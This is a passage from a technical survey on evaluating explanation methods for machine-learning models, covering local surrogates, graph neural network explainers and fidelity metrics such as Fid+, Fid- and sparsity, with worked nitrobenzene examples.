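|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.64 |

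If the evaluator deletes only one word at a time, (0.8, 0.8) has an infidelity of 0 and (0.4, 0.4) has 0.16. If all three deletions are equally likely, (0.4, 0.4) has the lower infidelity, about 0.107 against 0.213. The ranking flips when double deletions make up more than a fifth of the total, even though the model and the two explanations stay the same.

Neither explanation is the best possible when all three deletions are equally likely, since coefficients of about 0.53 each would lower the infidelity to 0.071. Yeh and colleagues derive a general formula for the best explanation under a given distribution of changes, and show that several existing methods are optimal for particular distributions. The gradient is optimal for very small changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which reports the drop caused by removing each feature, is optimal when whole features are removed one at a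 time. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, are optimal when groups of features are removed with a particular set of weights. For the two-word text, occlusion gives 0.8 and 0.8, while Shapley values give 0.4 and 0.4. An evaluator can make either of these standard methods score better than the other by choosing which deletions to test.

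Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a more general version of this point. When the model is too complex for the surrogate to match everywhere, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another. They conclude that looking for the "best" explanation without naming a neighbourhood is futile.

They also tested the effect on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from national statistics. They changed the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved, with less movement counting as better. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, occlusion and an approximation of Shapley values were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. Each method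 did well when the test changed the input in roughly the way the method does, so a benchmark with only one kind of change would partly measure how closely each method matches the test.

The number and size of the changes don't fully describe a neighbourhood either. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels from an image may remove little information, because the surrounding pixels contain almost the same information, so they also tried removing square patches. They intended infidelity for "significant perturbations", but evaluators can use any distribution of perturbations in the formula. If an evaluator only shifts the pixel values slightly, a low score is weak evidence that the explanation would predict the effect of removing part of the image.

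### Sampling on both sides of the boundary

Recent methods often try to improve fidelity by choosing samples more carefully. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the boundary where the predicted class changes, as Laugel and colleagues do. It first creates 150 points close to the instance by adding a little noise. An adversarial attack, which searches for a small change that alters the model's prediction, then pushes each point just across the boundary. A second attack pushes the result back to the original class. This gives 150 pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary, and a logistic regression trained on these pairs becomes the surrogate.

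ABLE was tested on six tabular datasets with three types of neural network each, using 100 test instances per dataset and ten random seeds. Its best version had an average $R^2$ of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best of the other baselines. Some version of ABLE came first in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. The largest gap was on a dataset of forest types, where the $R^2$ for one network was 0.026 with LIME and 0.972 with ABLE.

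These numbers probably overstate the improvement, because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE had to match the model close to the instance, while LIME had to match it wherever LIME's sampling procedure put its points. But ABLE's average score fell only from 0.908 to 0.890 when they enlarged its radius from 0.2 to 1.0, so its advantage doesn't depend on one very small region. A direct comparison would still need a common test region, like the balls that Laugel and colleagues used.

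*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which had lower error than LIME across all the datasets and classifiers tested. HF-LIME samples inside a ball, but it also replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a nonlinear one, so the better fit could come from the neighbourhood, the more flexible surrogate, or both.

Unlike LIME, ABLE's most accurate versions need access to the model's gradients. A version that uses only the model's outputs still averaged 0.831. A harder problem is that small steps don't always make sense for the data. All 22 features in ABLE's mushroom dataset are categories, such as colours, which Khadka and colleagues convert to numbers before adding noise. The network accepts a value partway between two colours, but no entry in the original dataset could have one. ABLE's $R^2$ of 0.975 for one of the mushroom networks therefore mostly measures agreement on inputs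 that could not occur in the original dataset.

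## Fitting a local surrogate to a graph model

Using LIME on a graph requires choosing what to switch off, which surrogate to fit and which altered graphs count as close to the original. The first methods to adapt LIME differ widely in these choices, and two of the four described below never remove an edge.

### Four adaptations from 2020 and 2021

GraphLIME changes nothing in the input. To explain how a model classifies one node, Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, collect the real nodes within a few steps of it, together with the model's prediction for each. "Near" therefore means a short walk through the graph. They then look for node features that vary along with the predictions, using a method called HSIC Lasso that can detect nonlinear relationships:

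$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\bar L-\sum_k \beta_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2+\rho\sum_k\beta_k$$

Here $\bar L$ is a table of how similar the model's predictions are for each pair of nodes, and $\bar K^{(k)}$ is a table of how similar each pair is in feature $k$. The first term sums the squared differences between the tables, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the lasso penalty. A feature gets a large weight $\beta_k$ if nodes that are alike in that feature also get similar predictions.

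GraphLIME's weights can't be negative, so they show that a feature matters but not in which direction. They also don't predict the model's output for a changed input. When Huang and colleagues repeated LIME's experiment with untrustworthy features, they used a separate linear model to simulate the user's expectations. In that test, with ten features per explanation on Cora, a citation network, GraphLIME scored 95.3% on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 89.3% for LIME. But a feature with the same value at every sampled node gets no weight, even if the model depends on it completely. GraphLIME also doesn't score edges, which Huang and colleagues left for future work.

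*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) changes only the node features of the input. It picks each node with a fixed probability and replaces its features with the average over all nodes. That probability determines how much the samples differ from the original. For each sample, it records yes or no for whether each node was changed and whether the prediction changed significantly. It then fits a Bayesian network to these records, which is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with conditional probabilities attached.

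Vu and Thai chose a Bayesian network as the surrogate because linear surrogates can't express interactions. A Bayesian network could distinguish the two-word models because it can store a separate probability for each combination. On a synthetic dataset they built so that no single neighbour determines a node's role, PGM-Explainer found 95% of the motif nodes, compared with 74% for a method based on Shapley values and 61% for GNNExplainer. As with other planted motifs, this measures plausibility. The yes-or-no records also omit the size of each change, and replacing features with their average does nothing if all nodes have the same features.

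*RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) does remove edges. It starts at the node to be explained and grows a connected subgraph outward, including each new edge with a fixed probability, so the samples keep nearby edges more often than distant ones. The surrogate is itself a GCN, trained to reproduce the original model's outputs on these subgraphs. Since nobody can read an explanation directly from a GCN, RelEx then learns an edge mask for the surrogate, much as GNNExplainer does for the original model. RelEx has the advantage of needing only the original model's outputs.

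That convenience seems to make the explanations little worse. Zhang and colleagues adapted Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure to edges, and on a synthetic dataset of trees with grids attached, the better version of RelEx scored 0.0884 and GNNExplainer 0.0885. On the 188-molecule MUTAG set, GNNExplainer was ahead by a similarly tiny margin. Neither result shows how well the surrogate imitates the model, because infidelity tests only the final mask. The measure also treats mask values as predicted drops in output, although neither method learns them for that purpose, so a mask could rank the edges well and still score badly because its values are too large.

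*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) scores nodes and features together. It switches a node off by cutting all its edges, and switches off a feature of the target node by setting it to its average. With $N$ nodes and $F$ features there are $2^{F+N-1}$ possible masks, so it samples some and fits a weighted linear surrogate whose coefficients are meant to be Shapley values. A node's Shapley value gives as much total weight to its effect when almost everything else is switched off as when almost everything else is left on. The explanation therefore doesn't favor small changes to the input, and is local only in the sense that it concerns one input.

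Removing edges from a graph also causes a problem that doesn't arise when removing words from a text. If a sample keeps a node three steps from the target but switches off everything between them, the node's messages can't reach the target, so the node appears to have no influence. Duval and Malliaros therefore keep one shortest path from the node to the target, which means the model runs on a graph containing edges that the mask has switched off.

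### One variable per edge

A more literal version of LIME would treat edges as it treats words, with one on/off variable and one coefficient per edge. Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, built something very close to this. For a graph with $m$ edges, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k \exp\left(-\frac{(m-\|z'_k\|_1)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\big(g(z'_k)-f(G_k)\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

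where $G_k$ is an altered graph, $z'_k$ has a 1 for each edge it keeps and a 0 for each it loses, $w$ holds the coefficients of the surrogate $g$, and $m-\|z'_k\|_1$ is the number of missing edges. The main departure from LIME is that they don't delete anything. They multiply the message along a perturbed edge by a number between 0 and 1, and a fractional value counts as a partly missing edge.

They compared this with several alternatives, including one that deletes each edge in turn and measures how far the output falls. The first two columns below give the share of correct edges that each method ranked highest, for house motifs and for benzene rings in molecules. The last column adds up the fall in output as they removed the five top-ranked edges from Cora one after another.

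| Method | BA-Shapes | Benzene rings | Removal test on Cora |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIME over edges | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.13 |
| Deleting one edge at a time | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.14 |
| Gradients (saliency maps) | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.78 |
| GNNExplainer (their own run) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Kasanishi and colleagues attribute LIME's results to its perturbing several edges at once, which lets it account for interactions between them. The removal test doesn't support this explanation, because deleting one edge at a time ignores interactions yet did slightly better on Cora and on both of the other networks they tried. LIME's clearer advantage there was speed, since single deletions took roughly four to ten times as long. They suggest that LIME did poorly on BA-Shapes because the nodes have no features, so the messages carry nothing meaningful. That can't be the whole reason, because their saliency maps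 also depend on the messages and scored 0.91.

Several choices in this recipe have no natural answer for graphs, beginning with the distance. Counting missing edges makes every single deletion equally near to the original, although the resulting graphs can be very different. In nitrobenzene:

| Bond removed | Edges lost | Atoms cut off from the largest piece | Rings left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carbon–carbon, in the ring | 1 | 0 | 0 |
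| Carbon–hydrogen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carbon–nitrogen | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Opening the ring is the smallest of the three changes if distance is measured by the number of atoms cut off, and the largest if it is measured by the number of rings destroyed. A chemist would probably choose ring count, but the right measure for a local explanation depends on what the model responds to, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

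Removing a bond can also isolate an atom, which the evaluator must then keep or drop. Suppose the evaluator removes a carbon–hydrogen bond and the model sums the final vectors of all nodes. If the hydrogen stays in the graph, it still adds a vector to the sum. If the evaluator drops it, the bond's coefficient also includes the effect of losing the atom. RelEx avoids this choice by sampling only connected subgraphs, which is reasonable for node classification but not for graph classification.

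Then there is the sampling. A graph with 20 edges has 1,048,576 subsets of edges, but only 211 of them lack at most two edges, and an evaluator could easily run the model on all of those. Which subsets to use makes a large difference. Imagine a model that gives nitrobenzene a probability of 0.9 if all six ring bonds are present and 0.1 otherwise. If each edge stays with probability one half, and all samples have equal weight, the best linear surrogate gives each ring bond a coefficient of

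$$0.8\times 0.5^5=0.025$$

and every other bond zero. If each edge stays with probability 0.9, the coefficient is $0.8 \times 0.9^5$, or about 0.47. The true effect of deleting one ring bond is 0.8, so both coefficients understate it, as LIME's did for words that mattered only together.

Toyokuni and Yamada (2023), in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC*, keep their samples closer to the original graph. They extended GraphLIME to structure by giving each node or edge an on/off variable. In one experiment, a model had to distinguish plain rings from wheels, which are rings with a central hub joined to every other node. They explained each wheel using the original graph and 200 copies, each with two random nodes missing, and their method found the hub more reliably than GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. They also tried removing nodes along random walks, and added optional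 penalties that favour whole groups of nodes or similar weights for connected nodes. These penalties make the explanation easier to read as a substructure, but they favour connected explanations whether or not the model uses connected parts. *QGraphLIME* (2025) has since applied this approach to quantum graph neural networks.

### Comparing predicted and observed change

A linear surrogate has a particular problem with edges, because messages pass along several edges in a row. Take a very simple two-layer model in which each node's new value is the sum of its neighbours' values. In nitrobenzene, let the two oxygens start at 1 and all other atoms at 0. After two rounds, the carbon next to the nitrogen has a value of 2, having received 1 from each oxygen by way of the nitrogen. If $c$ stands for the carbon–nitrogen bond and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the nitrogen–oxygen bonds, the output is

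$$c\,(a_1+a_2)$$

In the intact molecule all three variables equal 1, and the gradient is 2 for $c$ and 1 for each of the others. These numbers predict some deletions perfectly and fail on others:

| Bonds deleted | Actual drop | Drop predicted by the gradient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carbon–nitrogen | 2 | 2 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen | 1 | 1 |
| Both nitrogen–oxygen | 2 | 2 |
| Carbon–nitrogen and one nitrogen–oxygen | 2 | 3 |
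| All three | 2 | 4 |

No other set of three coefficients would match every row. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*. Near a given input, a GCN with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero) is linear in the node features, but if it has more than one layer, it isn't linear in the edges. In their expansion, $A$ stands in for the GCN's degree-normalised coefficients. If the model recalculates these after each edge change, even one layer is nonlinear in the edges.

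They therefore allow the surrogate $p$ to be any function, and score it by whether its output *changes* as the model's does:

$$\Delta(p)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p(X,A)-p(X-\epsilon_X,A-\epsilon_A)-\big(F(X,A)-F(X-\epsilon_X,A-\epsilon_A)\big)\big)^2\Big]$$

$F$ is the model's output for the class in question, and $\epsilon_X$ and $\epsilon_A$ are random changes to the node features and the adjacency matrix. Wang and colleagues call this quantity general unfaithfulness, so lower is better. When $p$ is linear, it is the same as infidelity. The evaluator still has to choose the distribution of changes. Because Wang and colleagues treat edges as positive numbers, a change may weaken an edge without removing it.

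Their own surrogate, KEC, has a separate term for each number of steps up to the model's number of layers $M$:

$$p(X,A)=\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^\top N(A^k)\,X\,w_k$$

The matrix $A^k$ counts the walks of $k$ steps between each pair of nodes, and $N$ normalises it. The vector $e$ selects the node to explain, and least squares gives the weights $w_k$. $A^2$ contains products such as $c\,a_1$, so without the normalisation the $k=2$ term could match the whole table above.

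On BA-Shapes and two citation networks, Wang and colleagues found KEC to be the most faithful method they tested, by up to three orders of magnitude. KEC had an advantage because they fit it by minimising the same quantity they used as the score. What they score also differs from the explanation a user sees, which is the gradient of $p$, with one number per edge. In the nitrobenzene example, the gradient would again be 2, 1 and 1, with the same errors for combined deletions.

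Wang and colleagues also apply their measure to subgraph explanations, by taking $p$ to be the original model run on the subgraph. This tests whether the model's outputs on the subgraph and the full graph respond alike to the same change. But an explanation subgraph normally implies that the model would give a similar output without the rest of the graph. A subgraph can score well without meeting this condition, because any constant difference between the outputs cancels out of the formula. For example, a subgraph that lowered the output by a fixed 0.5 under every change would get a perfect score.

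### Exact attributions and missing edges

Some researchers avoid the surrogate by designing the model so that its output splits exactly into contributions from the input. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace the usual layers of a GIN with B-cos units. If $x$ is a unit's input and $\hat w$ its weight vector, scaled to length one, the unit computes

$$|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,(\hat w\cdot x)$$

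This is an ordinary weighted sum multiplied by a factor that shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions. $B$ controls how quickly it shrinks, and they mostly use $B=2$. For any given graph, the whole network then amounts to multiplying the node features by one matrix, $W(X,A)$. Each feature's contribution is its value times its entry in the matrix, and the contributions add up exactly to the output.

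Because $W$ depends on the adjacency matrix, these contributions may not predict the effect of deleting an edge. Consider one unit with $\hat w=(1,0)$ and $B=2$, and suppose a node with features $(3,0)$ has one neighbour with features $(0,4)$. Their sum is $(3,4)$, whose cosine with $\hat w$ is 0.6, so the output is $0.6\times 3=1.8$. The decomposition assigns all 1.8 to the node itself and nothing to its neighbour. Yet deleting the edge between them removes the neighbour's message, which raises the cosine to 1 and the output by 1.2, to 3.

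Groß and colleagues write that faithfulness holds by construction. That is correct if faithfulness means accurately describing the calculation on the given graph, but it doesn't cover how the model responds to a changed graph, which their experiments don't test either. They compare the contributions with known motifs, and acknowledge that this measures plausibility. By that standard the results are very good. On a dataset of molecules with two halogen atoms attached to a benzene ring, the overlap with the correct atoms was 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. The design reduces accuracy on some other tasks. For example, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on a set of compounds screened against lung cancer. The method gives contributions for nodes and their features, and Groß and colleagues leave edge-level contributions to future work.

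Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, use a different kind of exactness. The contributions their method assigns add up to the difference between the model's logit for the actual input and its logit when all node features are zero. The method calculates these contributions by averaging the gradient along a straight path between the two inputs. This average is usually an approximation, but they build the network from polynomials, so they can calculate it exactly from a few points on the path. A network with four blocks needs only eight points.

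Here too, the contributions can add up to the output without matching the effects of individual deletions. One of the activations Feng and colleagues use can compute $z+z^2$. If a node and its only neighbour both have a feature value of 1, then $z=2$ and the output is 6, which the method splits into 3 and 3. Deleting the edge leaves $z=1$ and an output of 2, a drop of 4. In their tests, Feng and colleagues shuffled the features of selected nodes and found that their method identified influential nodes better than the alternatives. They kept all the edges in place, so these results don't show how well the method would predict the effect of deleting one.

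Exact predictions are possible in special cases. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) treats each layer's use of an edge as a separate copy, and shows that in a linear network the gradient for a copy is equivalent to the effect of removing that copy. But deleting the edge removes every copy at once, and the separate effects may not add up to the total effect. In the simple two-layer model above, suppose the carbon next to the nitrogen also starts at 1. Its value can now travel to the nitrogen and back over the same bond. Removing the bond from the first layer alone lowers the carbon's final value by 1, and removing it from the second layer alone lowers it by 3. Removing the bond from both layers lowers the value by 3, rather than by the sum of 4.

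To test single edges, the evaluator can delete each one in turn and rerun the model, which takes 14 runs for nitrobenzene. Testing every combination of its bonds would take 16,384 runs.

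## Scoring a subgraph by removing it or keeping it alone

Testing every combination of edges is rarely practical, so most graph papers test only the explanation subgraph as a whole. The evaluator either removes the subgraph or removes everything else, then measures how much the model's output changes. Researchers also call this fidelity, but it measures only the size of the real change, whereas LIME's loss and infidelity compare a *predicted* output or change with the real one.

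### From predicting a change to measuring one

The graph version of fidelity dates from 2019, when Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted several explanation methods from image classifiers to GCNs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each method gave every node a saliency score between 0 and 1. To test a method, they blanked out all nodes that scored above 0.01, ran the model again, and measured the drop in accuracy, which they called "fidelity".

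This definition no longer tests a prediction about the size of the change. An evaluator can check a LIME coefficient of 0.4 against how far the output falls. But an explanation that marks the nitro group in nitrobenzene implies only that removing the group should affect the predicted probability, not by how much, so the evaluator treats a bigger fall as better.

Scoring an explanation by how much the predicted probability falls when it is removed can penalise a correct explanation. Suppose a model's output depends a little on many bonds, and deleting the most important one lowers the probability by only 0.1. A surrogate that gives this bond a coefficient of 0.1 predicts the effect of the deletion exactly. A one-bond explanation that marks the same bond is also correct, since no other bond matters more, but its fidelity is only 0.1. A low score may therefore mean that the model relies on many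 bonds, not that the explanation is wrong.

### Fid+ and Fid-

Yuan and colleagues turned the idea into a pair of scores. Fid+ is how much the output changes when the evaluator removes the explanation subgraph, and higher is better. Fid- is how much it changes when the evaluator keeps only the explanation subgraph, and lower is better. Let $S_i$ be the explanation subgraph of graph $G_i$, $G_i \setminus S_i$ its complement, $\hat y_i$ the class that the model predicts for the intact graph, and $f(\cdot)_{\hat y_i}$ the probability of that class. Over $N$ graphs, the probability forms are

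$$\text{Fid+}^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{\hat y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{\hat y_i}\big)$$

$$\text{Fid-}^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{\hat y_i} - f(S_i)_{\hat y_i}\big)$$

The accuracy forms count how often the predicted class changes. If $\hat y(\cdot)$ is the predicted class for an altered graph and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, then

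$$\text{Fid+}^{acc} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat y(G_i \setminus S_i) = \hat y_i\big)$$

$$\text{Fid-}^{acc} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat y(S_i) = \hat y_i\big)$$

Suppose a model gives nitrobenzene a 0.9 probability of being mutagenic. The probability is 0.2 without the nitro group and 0.8 with the nitro group alone. In the probability form, Fid+ is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ and Fid- is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. In the accuracy form, Fid+ is 1 because removing the nitro group changes the predicted class, and Fid- is 0 because the nitro group alone preserves it. These numbers also depend on how the evaluator removes an edge.

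The accuracy form is easy to interpret across a dataset. For example, 19% of BA-Shapes nodes changed class in Himmelhuber and colleagues' six-edge test, which gives a Fid- of 0.19. It is crude for a single graph because it records only whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, a drop in the predicted class's probability from 0.9 to 0.51 scores 0, while a drop to 0.49 scores 1.

Fid+ measures whether the subgraph is necessary for the prediction, and Fid- measures whether it is sufficient. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) describes the ideal as a Fid+ close to 1 and a Fid- close to 0. In the probability form, Fid+ can't exceed the original probability, so an explanation of a prediction made with 60% confidence can score at most 0.6.

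Amara, Ying and colleagues, in *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for comparing explainers on node classification, combined the two into a characterization score, the weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{Fid-}}}$$

They set both weights to 0.5. For nitrobenzene, this gives

$$\frac{1}{0.5/0.7 + 0.5/0.9} \approx 0.79$$

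A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on the other. With a Fid+ of 0.1 and a perfect Fid- of 0, the score is 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

Many researchers now calculate these scores with PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs. Its function *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* follows GraphFramEx but returns only the accuracy forms. For the nitrobenzene example it would give 1 and 0, which make the characterization score 1 instead of 0.79. The function has a "model" version, which checks whether the predicted class changes, and a "phenomenon" version, which checks whether the prediction goes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The versions always agree when there are two classes, but when there are more, only the model version counts a switch from one wrong class to another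 as a change.

### The same names for different quantities

Readers can't safely compare fidelity scores from two papers without checking the formulas. Yuan and colleagues use signed differences, which can cancel out. If keeping only the subgraph lowers the probability by 0.3 for one graph and raises it by 0.3 for another, their Fid- is 0. *GInX-Eval* takes absolute values, which would give 0.3. It also uses the probability of the true label instead of the predicted one.

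Signed scores can also be negative. On Graph-Twitter, a set of tweets converted into graphs of words, Yuan and colleagues report a Fid- of −0.11 for SubgraphX, so the model was on average more confident when given only the explanation. They treat lower values as better, so −0.11 ranks above the 0 that a perfect match would score. An evaluator who wanted the explanation to reproduce the original output would count the increase in confidence as an error.

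Papers also use these names differently. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses "fidelity" for how close the subgraph's prediction is to the original. It calls quantities equivalent to the accuracy-form Fid+ and 1 − Fid- the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency, respectively. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calculates Fidelity+ by starting with nothing and adding the highest-scoring elements step by step, and a faster rise in the model's prediction is better. This is closer to a test of sufficiency, which Fid- normally measures.

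*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces Fid+ as the effect of removing important nodes, but then defines it as the effect of keeping them, and swaps Fid- to match. This may only be a slip in the write-up. But the paper gives the usual formula for the characterization score, and with the swapped definitions, the nitrobenzene explanation would score 0.15 instead of 0.79.

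Some papers report a single number, Fid+ minus Fid-. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, do this and call the result "Fidelity". The original output cancels out of the subtraction:

$$\big(f(G) - f(G\setminus S)\big) - \big(f(G) - f(S)\big) = f(S) - f(G\setminus S)$$

For nitrobenzene, this is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. It would still be 0.6 if the model gave the intact molecule a probability of 0.3, even though the explanation would then reproduce the model's output poorly.

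### Redundant and joint edges

Necessity and sufficiency come apart when parts of a graph interact. Take the two-word models from earlier, with two nitro groups, A and B, in place of the words. One model needs *either* group to give 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the other needs *both*:

| Model | Explanation | Output without it | Output with it alone | Fid+ | Fid- | Characterization score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
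| Either group is enough | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either group is enough | A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Both groups needed | A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Both groups needed | A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |

When either group alone is enough for the prediction, removing group A doesn't change the output because group B is still there. Group A therefore gets a Fid+ of 0, as an irrelevant hydrogen atom would. Fid- distinguishes the two, because the model outputs 0.9 for group A alone and 0.1 for the hydrogen alone.

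When the model needs both groups, Fid+ has the opposite fault. Group A is only half of the cause, but removing it changes the prediction as much as removing both, so it gets the same Fid+ as the complete explanation. Fid- reveals the omission. The same happens with two edges that matter only together. This fault may partly explain a result in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), where in one test Fid+ was highest for an explanation missing half the edges of the true one.

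The characterization score is highest for "A and B" in both models. That is sensible if the user wants everything that supports the prediction. A user who wants the smallest sufficient reason would prefer A alone in the first model, but that explanation scores zero.

Chen and colleagues argue that many explainers miss joint effects because they score edges one at a time. Their example is also a nitro group, whose two edges they say contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. They measure a part's contribution by how far the output falls when they remove it. By this measure, two edges can contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions only if each partly makes up for the loss of the other. The model where either group is enough behaves this way.

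But Chen and colleagues also say that a nitro group loses its meaning when split, which seems closer to the model that needs both parts. In that model, removing both parts lowers the output no more than removing one, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect would look larger than the sum only when starting with neither part and adding them, since each alone would add nothing and the two together would add 0.8.

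SeeExplainer scores blocks of a graph instead of single edges. It starts from the best-connected nodes, assigns every other node to one of them, and splits the resulting blocks according to how many edges they have per node. It then removes each block and each edge between blocks, and keeps those whose removal lowers the output more than removing an average single edge does. The blocks depend only on the shape of the graph, so they may not match the groups that the model treats as a unit.

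SeeExplainer had the highest Fid+ minus Fid- on all ten datasets, for both a GIN and a GCN. On the 188-molecule MUTAG set with a GIN, it scored 64.2 out of 100, compared with 41.3 for the next best method. Chen and colleagues also tested the explanations with either the blocks or the edges between them left out. On MUTAG, these partial explanations scored 11.5 and 16.1, which together are far less than the complete explanation's 64.2. The complete explanation scored higher than the two partial ones combined in 11 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, so joint effects seem common but not universal.

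### Size and the whole-graph loophole

The simplest way to get a good score is to mark the whole graph as the explanation, which gives the user no information. Keeping the whole graph changes nothing, so Fid- is exactly 0. Removing it leaves an empty graph, and if the model predicts a different class for that, the accuracy-form Fid+ is 1 and the characterization score is perfect. This fails only when the model predicts the same class for the empty graph as for the original. For example, a model might classify every molecule as harmless unless it contains a nitro group, so removing parts of a harmless molecule would never change the prediction.

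Pope and colleagues found something close to this. A simple gradient method had the highest fidelity on their three molecular datasets (tied on one of them). Its sparsity, the percentage of nodes left unmarked for both classes, was between 0.2% and 0.3%, and it marked almost the same atoms for both classes. Its explanation was therefore nearly the whole molecule, and blanking that out lowered accuracy by 53 percentage points on a toxicity dataset.

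The threshold of 0.01 probably contributed. Pope and colleagues scaled the scores to add up to 1 across all the atoms of a molecule and both classes. In a molecule with 25 atoms, evenly spread scores would each be 0.02, twice the threshold. On a dataset of enzyme inhibitors, another method matched the gradient method's fidelity of 0.38 while leaving about half of the atoms unmarked. The two methods would look equal on fidelity alone, but Pope and colleagues also reported sparsity and advised readers to weigh both measures.

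Yuan and colleagues define sparsity as the average share of the input that the explanation leaves out:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\right)$$

Here $|S_i|$ and $|G_i|$ count the elements, such as edges, in the explanation and in the graph. They recommend comparing explainers only at the same sparsity, and plot Fid+ and Fid- at several levels. To draw these curves from edge scores, an evaluator takes the top half of the edges as the explanation, then the top 40%, and so on, and recalculates Fid+ and Fid- each time. A good ranking should keep Fid- low until very few edges are left. An explanation that includes the whole graph has a sparsity of 0, so it can't be compared with explanations at any other level.

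Comparing explanations at equal sparsity isn't always fair. At a sparsity of 0.7, an explanation of nitrobenzene can contain 4 of the 14 bonds. If the model relies on the nitrogen's three bonds, the explanation can include all of them and one irrelevant bond. If the model relies on the six ring bonds, no explanation of that size can include them all, so even a perfect ranking of the bonds may have a poor Fid-.

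Amara and colleagues point out that selecting edges by a score threshold makes the size of the subgraph depend on the explainer, because some explainers assign high scores to many edges and others to very few. Keeping the top $k$ edges makes the size the same for every explainer, and they used ten edges in their main comparison. Ten edges are a small part of a large citation network but would be most of a nitrobenzene molecule.

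Larger explanations could account for some of SeeExplainer's advantage. Chen and colleagues averaged each method's score over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9, and SeeExplainer's score was practically identical at every level. They interpret this as stability and explain that the method generates its subgraph directly, without a size setting. But this suggests that SeeExplainer was scored on the same subgraph each time, while methods with a size setting had to return smaller ones as sparsity increased.

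### Comparing explainers with random edges

Removing 30% of a graph's edges is likely to disturb a model whichever edges they are. An explainer's Fid+ therefore means little until one knows what the same number of random edges would score. Yuan and colleagues made this comparison at a sparsity of 0.7, using the probability forms. The table has part of their results, for sentences converted into graphs (Graph-SST2), molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain (BBBP), and BA-2Motifs:

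| Method | Graph-SST2 Fid+ | Graph-SST2 Fid- | BBBP Fid+ | BBBP Fid- | BA-2Motifs Fid+ | BA-2Motifs Fid- |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random edges | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| SubgraphX | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.45 | −0.02 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

SubgraphX was clearly better than random on all three datasets. It has an advantage because it finds its subgraph by running the model on many altered graphs, a process that resembles the test. GNNExplainer's Fid+ was almost the same as for random edges, but its Fid- was somewhat better on the sentences and molecules.

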